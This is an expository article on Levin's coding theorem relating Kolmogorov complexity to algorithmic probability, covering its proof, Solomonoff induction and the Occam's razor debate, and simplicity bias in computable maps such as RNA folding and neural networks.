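# Levin's coding theorem: algorithmic probability and Kolmogorov complexity

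## What the theorem says and how it is proved

Levin's coding theorem is a result in algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the computer programs that produce it. The theorem relates two numbers defined for any finite string of bits x. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen computer print x and halt. The algorithmic probability m(x) is the chance that the same computer prints x and halts when fair coin flips supply its program. The theorem is that m(x) equals 2^−K(x), up to a constant factor that is the same for every x. It is named after Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov who worked on the probabilistic side of the theory in the early 1970s.

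One half of the theorem is easy to guess. A string with a short program is relatively likely to be produced by chance. The less obvious half rules out a string that has no short program but has so many long ones that their total probability is far above what the shortest contributes. Nearly all of the proof is devoted to this second half.

### Programs that mark their own end

The computer here is a prefix machine. It reads its program one bit at a time, with no marker to show where the program ends, and it must halt having read exactly the program. So no halting program can be the beginning of another, because the machine would already have stopped. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 could be the halting programs of such a machine, but 0 and 01 could not both be halting programs. Chaitin, in *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (1975), arrived at this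 requirement by thinking of the computer as a decoder at the receiving end of a noiseless channel. If messages follow each other without spaces, the receiver must be able to tell where each one ends.

Some prefix machines are universal, meaning they can run the programs of every other prefix machine after a preamble of fixed length for each machine. Chaitin's example reads its tape up to the first 1, counts the zeros before it, and simulates the machine with that number in a standard list, using the rest of the tape as the program. Running machine number 5 therefore requires six extra bits, 000001, whatever program follows.

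K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x on a fixed universal prefix machine U. The invariance theorem states that, for any other prefix machine V, K(x) is at most the length of the shortest program for x on V plus the length of a preamble that makes U simulate V. Since the preamble does not depend on x, the complexities of a string on two universal prefix machines differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string, though it may be large.

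A short program, a loop with a counter, can print a string of a million zeros. For an arbitrary string x of n bits, Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, gives the upper bound K(x) ≤ n + 2 log₂ n + c, where c is a constant. The program contains x itself, and the logarithmic term counts the extra bits needed to mark where x ends, about 40 for a string of a million bits. Most strings have no description much shorter than this, because there are too few short programs to describe them all.

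Now for the probability. Suppose the program 110 prints x. Three coin flips produce 110 with probability 1/8, and later flips make no difference because the machine has stopped. Suppose 01011 also prints x. Neither program is the beginning of the other, so the two events exclude each other and their probabilities add, to 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32. In general, writing |p| for the length of p,

m(x) = the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p that print x.

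The same reasoning limits the sum of 2^−|p| over all the halting programs p of a machine. Each program p corresponds to the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits after the point start with p, and this interval has length 2^−|p|. For example, 10 corresponds to the interval from 1/2 to 3/4. If no program is the beginning of another, the intervals do not overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality. For the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

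If the machine looped forever on 111 instead, the total would drop to 7/8. The universal machine has many such inputs, so the sum of m(x) over all strings x is less than 1. An assignment of weights with this property is called a semimeasure.

No program can compute m exactly, but one can approximate it from below. It runs all programs on U in parallel, giving each a few steps in turn, and whenever some p halts with output x, it adds 2^−|p| to a running total for x. The total never decreases and converges to m(x). There is no general way to tell how close the total is to m(x), since a program that has run for a billion steps may halt on the next one. Functions that can be approximated this way are called lower semicomputable.

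Among lower semicomputable semimeasures, m is the largest up to a constant factor, meaning that for every other one, μ, there is a fixed c > 0 such that m(x) ≥ c·μ(x) for all x. This property is called dominance. It holds because every such μ is the output distribution of some prefix machine fed coin flips, and there is a fixed positive chance that the flips fed to U begin with that machine's preamble. In ordinary analysis, no convergent series of positive terms is largest in this sense, because another convergent series always outgrows it by an unbounded factor, as Levin points out in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984). A largest lower semicomputable semimeasure does exist, because a program can list all of them, and a weighted sum of the whole list dominates each member.

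### The statement and its easy half

The coding theorem, in full: there is a constant C such that, for every string x,

2^−K(x) ≤ m(x) ≤ C·2^−K(x).

C depends only on the machine U. Taking logarithms gives K(x) = −log₂ m(x), up to a bounded number of bits.

The left-hand inequality holds because the shortest program for x is one of the programs in the sum that defines m(x), and it contributes 2^−K(x).

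### From many long programs to one short one

To prove the right-hand inequality, we build a prefix machine D on which every x has a program of about −log₂ m(x) bits, then use the invariance theorem to transfer the result to U.

If m were computable, this would be routine, because Claude Shannon's information theory shows how to turn probabilities into codewords. An outcome of probability 1/8, for example, gets a codeword of about 3 bits. But the probabilities are available only as estimates that keep rising, so the construction has to assign codewords before the final probabilities are available.

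The algorithm runs all programs in parallel, as above, and keeps a running total for each string. Whenever the total for x reaches 2^−k for some k smaller than any before, the algorithm requests a new codeword of k + 1 bits for x. If the total passes several powers of 1/2 at once, only the largest counts. A string may collect several codewords, and the older, longer ones stay valid but are wasteful.

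All these codewords fit because their lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality. The requests for a single x all have different lengths, so if the shortest has k + 1 bits, together they take up less than 2^−(k+1) + 2^−(k+2) + … = 2^−k. The extra bit in k + 1 leaves room for the abandoned codewords. The running total for x reached 2^−k, so 2^−k is at most m(x). Adding over all strings therefore gives at most the sum of all m(x), which is at most 1.

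However, the requests arrive one at a time, and a codeword can't be changed once it is assigned. Suppose two requests for 2 bits come in, followed by one for 1 bit. The total is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1, so there is enough room for all three. But if the first two are assigned 00 and 10, neither 0 nor 1 is available for the third. Chaitin's rule prevents this by always assigning the first available codeword of the right length, here 00, then 01, then 1. He credits N. J. Pippenger with the proof that the rule never fails. Under this rule, the free part of the line from 0 to 1 always consists of intervals whose lengths are different powers of 1/2. If all of them are shorter than 1/4, for example, their total length is also less than 1/4, because any finite sum 1/8 + 1/16 + … is less than 1/4. So a request can fail only if it needs more than the entire free space, and the Kraft inequality rules that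 out.

The machine D decodes a codeword by rerunning the procedure from the beginning, in the same order, until the procedure assigns that codeword to some string. D then prints the string and halts. It needs no stored table, which would have to be infinite. D reads another bit only when the bits read so far are a proper prefix of a codeword already assigned, which makes it a prefix machine.

What remains is counting. The last power of 1/2 that the total for x reaches is at least half of m(x), so the shortest codeword for x has at most −log₂ m(x) + 2 bits. If U needs a preamble of d bits to simulate D, then

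K(x) ≤ −log₂ m(x) + 2 + d,

which is the right-hand inequality with C = 2^(d+2).

### An example, and what the constant does to it

Suppose exactly eight programs print x, each 10 bits long, and, for simplicity, that there have been no requests for other strings yet. As the programs halt one after another, the estimate rises from 2^−10 to 2^−7.

| Programs halted so far | Estimate of m(x) | New codeword for x |
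|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^−10 | 00000000000 (11 bits) |
| 2 | 2^−9 | 0000000001 (10 bits) |
| 4 | 2^−8 | 000000001 (9 bits) |
| 8 | 2^−7 | 00000001 (8 bits) |

The third, fifth, sixth and seventh programs to halt raise the estimate without reaching a new power of 1/2, so they trigger no request. The four codewords take up 15/2048 of the line, slightly less than m(x) = 16/2048.

Eight 10-bit programs have become one 8-bit program, but that program runs on D. On U it takes 8 + d bits, where d is the length of a preamble that has to specify a simulator of U, a scheduler for running infinitely many programs and the bookkeeping for codewords. There is no reason to expect d to be below 2. It might be hundreds or thousands of bits, depending on U, and the proof would then bound K(x) only by a few hundred or a few thousand, whereas the 10-bit programs already show that K(x) is at most 10. The theorem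 therefore gives no useful information about one short string, and for any single string a large enough C makes the inequality true. The theorem has content because the same d works for all strings.

If 2^20 programs of 100 bits each print x, then m(x) is at least 2^−80 and x gets a codeword of at most 81 bits, which is at least 19 bits shorter than those programs before adding the constant d. In general, if 2^s programs of n bits print x, then so does some program of at most n − s + 1 + d bits. If d is 500, this program is guaranteed to be shorter than n bits once s exceeds 501, and the guaranteed difference grows without limit as s increases.

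A string with many long programs must therefore also have a short one. If N programs for x have at most K(x) + n bits each, then each contributes at least 2^−(K(x)+n) to m(x). Since m(x) is at most C·2^−K(x), N is at most C·2^n. Chaitin draws this corollary immediately after the theorem. For n = 0, it means that every string has at most C shortest programs, with the same C for all strings.

The theorem also lets one prove facts about program length by reasoning about probabilities, which is often easier. For example, Levin shows without constructing a program that the complexity of a pair of strings (x, y) is at most K(x) + K(y) plus a constant. He gives each pair the weight m(x)·m(y). These weights form a lower semicomputable semimeasure on pairs, so by dominance the algorithmic probability of the pair is at least a constant times m(x)·m(y). Taking negative logarithms and applying the coding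 theorem gives the bound.

### How far the equality reaches

K(x) is not computable. If some program computed it, a slightly longer program could search for the first string of complexity above a million and print it. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. Gács describes a sequence of upper estimates that descends to K(x), with no indication of when to stop. The proof of the coding theorem has the same limitation. It specifies the decoder completely, and the codewords for x get shorter as the procedure runs, but an observer can never be sure that no shorter one will appear.

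The exact match also depends on using prefix machines. Kolmogorov's original measure, now usually called plain complexity, comes from machines that receive information about where the program ends in addition to the program itself. On such a machine every string can be a halting program. The 2^n strings of n bits then contribute a total weight of 1 for each n, so the sum over all programs is infinite and does not define a probability. Vitányi (2013) makes this point in *Conditional Kolmogorov complexity and universal probability*. Plain complexity and −log₂ m(x) agree only up to a term logarithmic in the length of x. This term is negligible next to the complexity of a long string, but Levin objected that errors of this size can exceed the finer quantities that the theory is meant to measure, such as the information that two strings share.

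The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine has y on an extra tape. A conditional coding theorem would relate it to a conditional probability. The textbook definition of that probability divides the probability of the pair (x, y) by the total probability of all pairs with the same y. Vitányi proves that the coding theorem is false for this quotient. For every length n, there are x and y, with y of n bits, for which K(x|y) and the negative logarithm of the quotient differ by an amount that grows like log n.

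The problem arises with the number K(y). A shortest program for y has length K(y), so it determines both y and K(y), and the pair is no more complex than y alone, up to a constant. The quotient therefore gives K(y) a conditional probability, given y, of at least some fixed positive constant. Yet computing K(y) from a string y of length n can take a program of about log₂ n bits, by a result of Robert Solovay that Chaitin reports.

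Vitányi repairs this by dropping the quotient and defining m(x|y) directly, as a largest function that is lower semicomputable and sums to at most 1 over x for each y. The theorem then holds, by essentially the proof above with y on the extra tape. Vitányi wrote out that proof because he found that several publications relied on the result but none contained a complete proof. Chaitin's 1975 repair keeps the quotient but changes the condition, giving the machine a shortest program for y instead of y. Both y and K(y) can be computed from that program, so the discrepancy disappears.

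### Who proved it

Vitányi, like many others, cites a single article for both dominance and the coding theorem: Levin (1974), *Laws of Information Conservation (Nongrowth) and Aspects of the Foundation of Probability*. The article does not fully support this. It introduces a new definition of the information that one sequence carries about another, and its main results are that neither random nor algorithmic processes can increase this information. Even these results came without proofs, which *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (Vereshchagin, 2019) addresses. In the Russian original, the prefix complexity of x appears in a short paragraph. Levin then uses P(x), "the a priori probability of the number x", to denote 2 to the power of minus that complexity, so the equality is a definition there. For a detailed treatment of prefix complexity,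 he refers to two papers then in press, one of his own and one by Péter Gács on the symmetry of algorithmic information.

By 1984 Levin was defining complexity as the negative logarithm of the universal measure m. He then proved, in a proposition headed "Coding", that codes of that length exist and that no prefix algorithm does better by more than a constant. The theorem makes this definition equivalent, up to a constant, to the one based on shortest program length, so either can be the starting point.

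Chaitin's 1975 paper contains a full proof, and the argument above largely follows it. The journal received his manuscript in April 1974, three months after *Problemy Peredachi Informatsii* received Levin's. Levin later acknowledged that Chaitin had found several of these results independently. Chaitin in turn credited D. G. Willis with knowing some of the basic ideas by 1970.

Algorithmic probability is older than the theorem. Levin traces the universal measure to his 1970 survey with Zvonkin, *The Complexity of Finite Objects and the Development of the Concepts*, which opens with Kolmogorov's definition of complexity and notes related work by Ray Solomonoff in the United States. Solomonoff had published the idea of an a priori probability based on programs in 1964, a year before Kolmogorov's paper on complexity. He wanted it for prediction, which requires a slightly different quantity,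 the probability M(x) that the machine's output begins with x. The tight match with program length does not hold for M(x).

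## Solomonoff's prior, Occam's razor and the sequence version that fails

Solomonoff's method predicts the next item in a sequence from what a random program would print next. It uses a monotone machine, which reads input bits and writes output bits one at a time, never erases what it has written, and need not halt. M(x) is the probability that the output of a universal monotone machine, fed coin flips, begins with x. After the data x, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

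The string of n zeros shows why m is unsuitable for this purpose. A program contributes to m only if it prints n zeros and stops, so it has to specify n, and the string's m-value is 2^−K(n) up to a constant factor. For most n near a million, K(n) is about 20 bits or more. M stays above a fixed positive number however large n is, because the coin flips have a fixed chance of beginning with a program that prints zeros forever.

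Used as a predictor, m would never learn the pattern. A million zeros followed by a 1 is about as hard to specify as a million and one zeros, and the same holds at other lengths, so m always gives the two strings similar weight. Under M, the probability of a 1 after n zeros is 2^−K(n) up to a constant factor, because specifying where the zeros end amounts to specifying n. This probability tends to zero, but not smoothly, because some large numbers have short descriptions. For example, a 1 is more probable after exactly 2^20 = 1,048,576 zeros than after a typical number of zeros of that size.

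### Mixing all the hypotheses

The same predictions come from a more familiar method, a weighted mixture of hypotheses. Let a hypothesis h be any lower semicomputable rule that gives each string x a probability h(x) that the data begin with x. (As with M, the probabilities of x0 and x1 may add up to less than that of x, since the output may stop.) Each hypothesis has a positive prior weight w(h), the weights total at most 1, and the mixture is the sum of w(h)·h(x) over all hypotheses. Lang (2025) proves in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* that M is exactly such a mixture if w(h) is the probability that the coin flips begin with a code for h. With weights 2^−K(h), where K(h) is the complexity of the number of h in a fixed computable list, the mixture equals M up to a constant factor.

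Predicting from a mixture is ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, "always 0" with weight 1/16 and "fair coin" with weight 1/4. After ten zeros, the first still has weight 1/16, and the weight of the second has fallen to 1/4 × 1/1024 = 1/4096. The odds are 256 to 1 for "always 0", so the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is 1/257 × 1/2 = 1/514.

Log loss is a standard measure of how good predictions are. A predictor that gave probability p to what then happened has a loss of −log₂ p bits, and its losses over a whole sequence add up to −log₂ of the probability it gave the sequence. The mixture gives a sequence x probability at least w(h)·h(x), so its total loss exceeds that of h by at most −log₂ w(h) bits. With weights 2^−K(h), a hypothesis of complexity 500 can therefore beat the mixture by at most about 500 bits in total, even over a billion predictions.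 If the data come from a computable probability distribution, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

### What the coding theorem adds

The coding theorem is needed only to show which weights are best. For any lower semicomputable prior w on the list of hypotheses, w(h) is at most a constant times m(h) by dominance, and m(h) is at most a constant times 2^−K(h) by the coding theorem. So no such prior can improve on the weights 2^−K(h) by more than a constant factor, or on the loss bound by more than a constant number of bits. The constant depends on w, however. Someone who suspects a particular hypothesis can give it weight 1/2, and the advantage for that hypothesis may be large.

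For strings, the theorem also settles whether simplicity should mean one short program or many programs. In *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Soares (2022) argued for counting all of them. On his measure, two 17-bit programs are as good as one 16-bit program. He reasoned that a program that draws a three-dimensional scene has to choose an origin and a direction for each axis. Those choices make the program longer, but if every choice gives a similarly short program, they hardly make the scene more complicated. He said the same of the laws of physics, which work under many equivalent conventions. He also pointed out that Solomonoff's method already counts this way. If one 4-bit program predicts 0 and three 5-bit programs predict 1, the weights are 1/16 and 3/32, so 1 is the better bet.

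Commenters replied that the two measures differ by at most a constant, which is the coding theorem for finite strings. Soares accepted this in an edit but kept part of his point. If the constant were 10 bits, a cluster of long programs could still together have 1,024 times the probability of the shortest one, and whether we live in such a world would be an empirical question.

He may have conceded too much, because his post was about functions and physical laws, and the theorem is about strings. Its proof depends on recognizing which programs print x. The same method doesn't work for functions, because no algorithm can check in general whether two programs agree on infinitely many inputs. Lang concludes that the coding theorem probably fails for functions.

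Lang also shows, with an argument he credits to Cole Wyeth, that the probability of randomly generating a code for h can change by an unbounded factor between universal machines. For example, a machine that requires the code for each hypothesis to appear twice is still universal, but it lowers a weight of 2^−100 to 2^−200 or less. The weights 2^−K(h) change by at most a constant factor between machines. Both priors nevertheless give the same M up to a constant factor, so the choice between them changes the weights of the hypotheses but hardly affects the probabilities of the data.

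### The conjecture for sequences

The natural counterpart of the coding theorem for M uses monotone complexity Km(x), the length of the shortest input that makes the machine produce output beginning with x. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* attributes to Levin the conjecture that Km(x) equals −log₂ M(x) up to a constant. Km(x) is at least −log₂ M(x), up to a constant, for the same reason as in the case of m. But Gács showed in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* (1983) that the reverse inequality is false.

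The gap can't be very large. Write L for −log₂ M(x). Then, for constants c and c′,

L − c ≤ Km(x) ≤ L + log₂ L + 2 log₂ log₂ L + c′.

For the upper bound, fix a number k and consider all strings with M above 2^−k. These strings form a tree. At most 2^k of them can be mutually incompatible, meaning that none is the beginning of another, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. So k bits are enough to label every branch, and a machine given k can assign the labels as its estimates of M rise. A program for x then consists of k, encoded so that the machine can tell where it ends, followed by a k-bit label. With k just above L, the label takes about L bits, and encoding k accounts for the logarithmic terms. Uspensky and Shen (1996) obtain the bound by a two-stage description of this kind in *Relations Between Varieties of Kolmogorov Complexities*. Since L is at most n plus a constant for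 a string of n bits, the gap is at most about log₂ n.

The discrete theorem could be stated without k because codewords of all lengths fitted into a single code. For sequences they don't fit, because the strings are nested. As in the earlier proof, each input can be represented as an interval between 0 and 1. M(x) is the total length of all the pieces that belong to x, while Km(x) depends only on the longest unbroken piece. Any piece that belongs to x1 also belongs to x, so it can't be used for a string incompatible with x.

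Gács turned this into a game between two players, User and Server. User requests space for strings and may increase the requests later. Server assigns space permanently, and must give each string one unbroken piece as large as its request. Here is a simple case, with two incompatible strings u and v:

1. User requests 1/16 for u0 and 1/16 for v0. Server puts them side by side in an interval of length 1/8.
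2. User requests 1/16 for u1 and 1/16 for v1. Now u and v each need an unbroken 1/8, since a string's request must cover those of its extensions.
3. The two old pieces block each other, so Server has to find two fresh intervals of 1/8. It has used 3/8 of the line for requests that total 1/4.

If Server had left a gap beside each of the first pieces, User could have stopped making requests for u and v. Requests totalling 1/8 would then have taken up 1/4 of the line, including gaps too small for any later request of 1/8 or more.

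In the discrete case, outgrown pieces are also wasted, but they at most double the space required. In a tree, User can repeat the trick among the extensions of u, then among their extensions, and the losses at each level add up. With a deep enough tree, User can force the ratio of used to requested space above any bound. If Server's moves come from the universal machine, User's requests define a semimeasure that M dominates, and the gap between Km and −log₂ M is unbounded over the strings on which Server fails.

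The size of the gap depends on the alphabet. Gács states in his abstract that the known upper bound is the best possible, but Uspensky and Shen note that he worked with sequences of natural numbers. For binary strings, his proof gives only a lower bound that grows like the inverse of Ackermann's function, which grows so slowly that it is hard to distinguish from a constant. Day (2009) proved a much larger lower bound in *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability*: for infinitely many lengths n, some n-bit string has a gap of at least log₂ log₂ n, minus a term of order log log log n. There are also infinitely many lengths n at which every string has a gap below log log log n.

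At n = 1,000,000, the single logarithm is about 20 and the double logarithm about 4.3, before any constants. Both are small next to a million bits. Still, "the most probable data are the data with the shortest program" is only approximately true of the quantity that Solomonoff's method uses, and in this case a proved result supports Soares's preference for counting every program.

### Does this justify Occam's razor?

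Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler explanations. Solomonoff and later advocates, including Ming Li, Paul Vitányi and Marcus Hutter, have seen the theory as a foundation for it. Li and Vitányi write in their textbook that Solomonoff's proposal "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction, which is how to justify inferences from past to future. The argument assumes only that the data come from some computable source. M then predicts well, and it favours data with short programs, so a preference for simplicity seems to lead to the truth.

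This only appears to conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning algorithm beats any other on average over all possible problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) argues that those theorems weight all problems equally, whereas Solomonoff's method favours structured ones. It remains open why this bias should be right.

Tom Sterkenburg argued in 2016 that the theory does not justify Occam's razor. In his survey *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), he writes that M is provably a good predictor because of its dominance, and that it is unclear what simplicity adds. The loss bound above requires only that every hypothesis have positive weight. A prior that gave each of the thousand simplest hypotheses a weight of 2^−1000, and divided the rest among the more complicated ones, would also converge to the truth.

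Defenders can reply that such a prior would learn slowly. If the truth is one of the simplest hypotheses, the prior's guarantee allows about 1,000 bits of extra loss. By the coding theorem, every semicomputable prior gives each hypothesis h, including complex ones, at most a constant times 2^−K(h), so none can beat the simplicity weights by more than a constant. This is a real advantage of those weights, but it doesn't justify the razor. Even the perverse prior just described satisfies the bound, with a large constant. So the theorem doesn't establish that we should prefer Solomonoff's prior to its rivals, and if the true hypothesis is complicated, one of those rivals may learn it sooner.

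Sterkenburg also argues that each of Solomonoff's predictors can be written without any preference for short programs. Suppose the coin that feeds the machine lands 1 with probability 0.9. A program of ten 1s then has probability of about 0.35, while the one-bit program 0 has probability 0.1, so shorter programs are no longer always more probable. Yet he and others proved that, taken over all suitable universal machines, biased coins yield exactly the same class of predictors as fair ones.

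But rewriting M doesn't change its values, so −log₂ M(x) still stays within a logarithmic term of Km(x). A defender can therefore say that the preference for compressible data is a property of M itself. That seems correct, but it doesn't answer the original question of whether this property is the reason M predicts well.

Predictions also depend on the choice of machine. Let x be a 100-bit string with M(x) below 2^−90, which is true of more than 99.9% of such strings. Build a new machine that prints x followed by 1 if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise runs the old machine on the remaining input. The new machine is universal, and programs for the old machine need only one extra bit to run on it. After x, however, it assigns a probability of at least 1 − 2^−90 to the next bit being 1. A similar machine would assign the same high probability to 0. Sterkenburg stresses that for any given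 sequence, a change of machine can alter the ratio of probabilities by any amount.

The choice of machine matters less for long sequences, because the difference between any two machines fixed in advance is bounded by a constant, and on data from a computable source the predictions of both converge to the true probabilities. But convergence does not guarantee that the next prediction is accurate. A defender may add that a machine with x built in is contrived and that we should use a natural one. This has some force in practice, but describing a machine as simple already requires a language in which to measure its simplicity. Any argument for one natural machine has to come from outside the theory, as Sterkenburg says.

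The assumption of a computable source is also open to doubt, since nature may not be computable. Defenders have a better answer to this objection, because the loss bound holds for every sequence, whatever produced it. M does nearly as well as any computable predictor, and those are the only predictors anyone could use. But M itself is not computable, and no computable predictor can replace it. Hilary Putnam showed why in 1963. Given any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence that defeats it by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives probability 1/2 or less.

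Solomonoff's own answer was that algorithmic probability could serve as a "gold standard", which real systems approximate by limiting the running time of programs. Sterkenburg reports a dilemma that Sven Neth raised against this in 2023. Defenders answer the objection that predictions depend on the machine by saying that they converge in the long run, and the objection that M is incomputable by saying that we can approximate it. These replies can't be used together, because computable approximations lose the guarantee of convergence, and two of them may disagree forever about data from the same computable source.

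An approximation to M need not stay fixed, because the limits on computation can be raised indefinitely, which recovers M in the limit. But this gives little guidance at any finite stage. Sterkenburg observes that every computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's method for some choice of machine and time limit. The advice to approximate M therefore excludes no computable predictor until someone specifies the machine, and that choice is an assumption about which patterns to expect. Lang, who is more sympathetic to the method, suggests that approximating it may become useful over long histories of observation. Over short ones, he would put more trust in the priors that evolution has given human brains.

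## Computable systems: bounding probabilities and estimating complexity

Most systems that scientists study are not universal machines. A program that predicts how RNA folds, for example, takes a sequence of fixed length and always returns a shape. It is a computable map f from a finite set of inputs to outputs. Let P(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen input gives the output x. One half of the coding theorem still holds for P(x), and the proof is easier.

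### What can be proved

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derive the bound for a map f with inputs of size n. Given f and n, a short program can run f on every input and list all the outputs with their exact probabilities. The program can then build a standard code directly from these probabilities because they are final, unlike the estimates for a universal machine, which keep rising.

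The Shannon–Fano–Elias code divides the line from 0 to 1 into one interval per output, each as long as the output's probability. The codeword for x is the start of the binary expansion of its interval's midpoint, with just enough digits to single out the interval. This takes about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits. Anyone who has f and n can recover x from this codeword with a decoding program of fixed length. Therefore K(x|f,n) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + O(1), or

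P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f,n) + O(1)),

where O(1) is a number of bits that does not depend on x.

There is no matching lower bound. The coding theorem's lower bound relies on the shortest program for x being a possible input, but the inputs of an ordinary map are not programs in a general language. For example, a map that copies its input and sets the last bit to 1 never outputs a string of zeros, however simple that string is.

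### What has to be assumed

The theorem is hard to use, because K(x|f,n) depends on the map and no program can compute it. The dependence on the map is the smaller problem. K(x) exceeds K(x|f,n) by at most K(f) + K(n) bits and a constant, which hardly matters if the map is simple and the outputs are complex. Dingle and colleagues then replace K(x) by an approximate complexity K̃(x) and absorb the unknown constants into two numbers, a and b:

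P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b).

This is no longer a theorem. They call it an ansatz, a working assumption to be judged by its results, and they expect it to hold under five conditions:

1. The map is simple, so K(f) + K(n) is far below the complexity of a typical output.
2. There are many more inputs than outputs, which leaves room for some outputs to be much more probable than others.
3. The number of outputs is itself large.
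4. The map is nonlinear, since linear maps favour no output.
5. The map does not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π, which have short programs but look random to a compressor.

Their K̃ comes from the Lempel–Ziv algorithm of 1976, which splits a string into distinct patterns. They count the patterns in both reading directions, take the average and multiply it by the logarithm of the string's length. If b is 0 and the bound for the most complex output is about 1/N, where N is the number of outputs, then the slope a is log₂ N divided by the largest value of K̃.

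If a = 1 and b = 0, an output with a complexity of 10 bits has a probability of at most 2^−10, about one in a thousand, and one with a complexity of 30 bits has a probability of at most 2^−30, about one in a billion. These are only upper bounds, so the 10-bit output need not be a million times more probable than the 30-bit one, and may even be less probable. The bounds also don't imply that a random input will probably give a simple output, because there may be a million times as many outputs at 30 bits as at 10.

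### How well the bound does

RNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide that folds as some of them pair. For chains of length 55, there are about 10^33 sequences and 10^13 shapes. Dingle and colleagues folded 20,000 random sequences by computer and wrote each shape as a 110-bit string. They estimated each shape's probability with a separate sampling method because there were too many sequences to fold them all. They also sampled a million parameter settings of a circadian clock model with nine differential equations and 15 parameters. Its output was a 50-bit string that recorded whether the concentration of a chemical was rising or falling at each step.

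| System | Share of outputs that takes up half the inputs | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA, length 55 | under 0.1% | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Circadian clock | 2% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Financial trading model | 0.6% | 0.60 | −4.38 |
| Rules for plant growth | 3% | 0.13 | 2.41 |
| Random 32 × 32 matrix | under 0.1% | no simplicity bias | no simplicity bias |

In the first four systems, probability fell steeply with complexity, and the bound described the upper edge of the data well. For the clock, most of the sampled outputs were within a factor of 10 to 100 of the bound. The slopes are predictions because they came from the formula for a, though b came from the sampled data. With a slope of 0.32, 20 extra bits of K̃ lower the bound by a factor of only about 84, compared with a million in the example above.

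The matrix map is the most informative case because it shows that strong bias is not enough for simplicity bias, and that the simplicity of the map also matters. It multiplies a 32-bit input by a matrix of randomly chosen entries, each 1 or −1, and records which of the 32 results are negative. The outputs were as unequal in probability as the RNA shapes, but their probability was unrelated to their complexity. The map violates the simplicity condition because its 1,024 random entries contain far more information than a 32-bit output. To test this explanation, Dingle and colleagues built 20 × 20 matrices in which each row is the previous one shifted by one place, so the first row determines the whole matrix. Simplicity bias appeared only when the first row was very simple.

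The pseudorandomness condition is harder to check, because the usual evidence for it is that no output is both probable and complex, which is also what the bound predicts. The condition may not be strictly necessary either. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, point out that the logistic map, a standard example of chaos, shows simplicity bias although it can generate pseudorandom patterns. They say it is not yet fully understood which systems have the bias. Their version of the bound limits the probability that a mutation turns one biological shape into another, using the extra information needed to describe the new shape given the old. They tested five biological models, and the expected pattern appeared in all except perhaps a simplified model of proteins, but the bound rarely passed all three of their accuracy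 tests.

### Simple outputs that are rare

Many simple outputs have probabilities far below the bound. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) explains these low probabilities by the low complexity of the inputs. One can describe an input by giving its output and the input's position in the list of all inputs with that output. Suppose the inputs are 30 bits long, and only 32 of them produce a particular output of complexity 5 bits. The position takes another 5 bits, so each of those inputs has a description of about 10 bits, plus a constant, while a typical 30-bit input needs about 30 bits.

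The output in this example has probability 2^−25, which is 20 bits below its upper bound of 2^−5, and its inputs are 20 bits simpler than typical ones. In general, an output Δ bits below the bound can come only from inputs at least Δ bits simpler than random ones, up to a constant. Such inputs are rare, so outputs Δ or more bits below the bound have a total probability of at most about 2^(−Δ+1), or 0.2% for Δ = 10. The bound is therefore close for most inputs, even if it is far off for most outputs.

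In the 2020 paper's example from RNA of length 15, two symmetric shapes have the same complexity, 21.4 bits, but one is 560 times as probable as the other. The rare one contains several isolated pairs, which are physically hard to form, and only specially ordered sequences fold into it. The most complex of those sequences has a complexity of 8.6 bits, compared with 21.4 for the common shape. Knowing the complexity of the inputs improves the estimate of P(x), but it usually requires running the map on all of them, which is feasible only for small systems.

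### A neural network as a map

A neural network computes a function from inputs to outputs, and its weights determine which function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) treats the weights as the input to another input–output map, the parameter-function map, whose output is the whole function. This map is simple in the required sense because a short program can read a list of weights, put them into the network and evaluate it on every possible input.

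Their main test used a network with 7 binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one binary output. The inputs have 2^7 = 128 possible combinations, so a function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such functions. The network can express almost all of them. If random weights made them equally likely, we would not expect any function to appear twice in a feasible sample.

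In samples of up to 10^10 random weight settings, some functions appeared many times. Their frequencies closely followed a form of Zipf's law, in which the r-th most frequent function has probability 1/(r ln 2^128). This gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. If the law holds for all 2^128 functions, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but that is an extrapolation, since 10^10 samples can't measure probabilities much below 10^−10. In a sample of 10^8, every function of high probability had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Other complexity measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results, and changing the distribution of the weights had little effect on the ranking curve.

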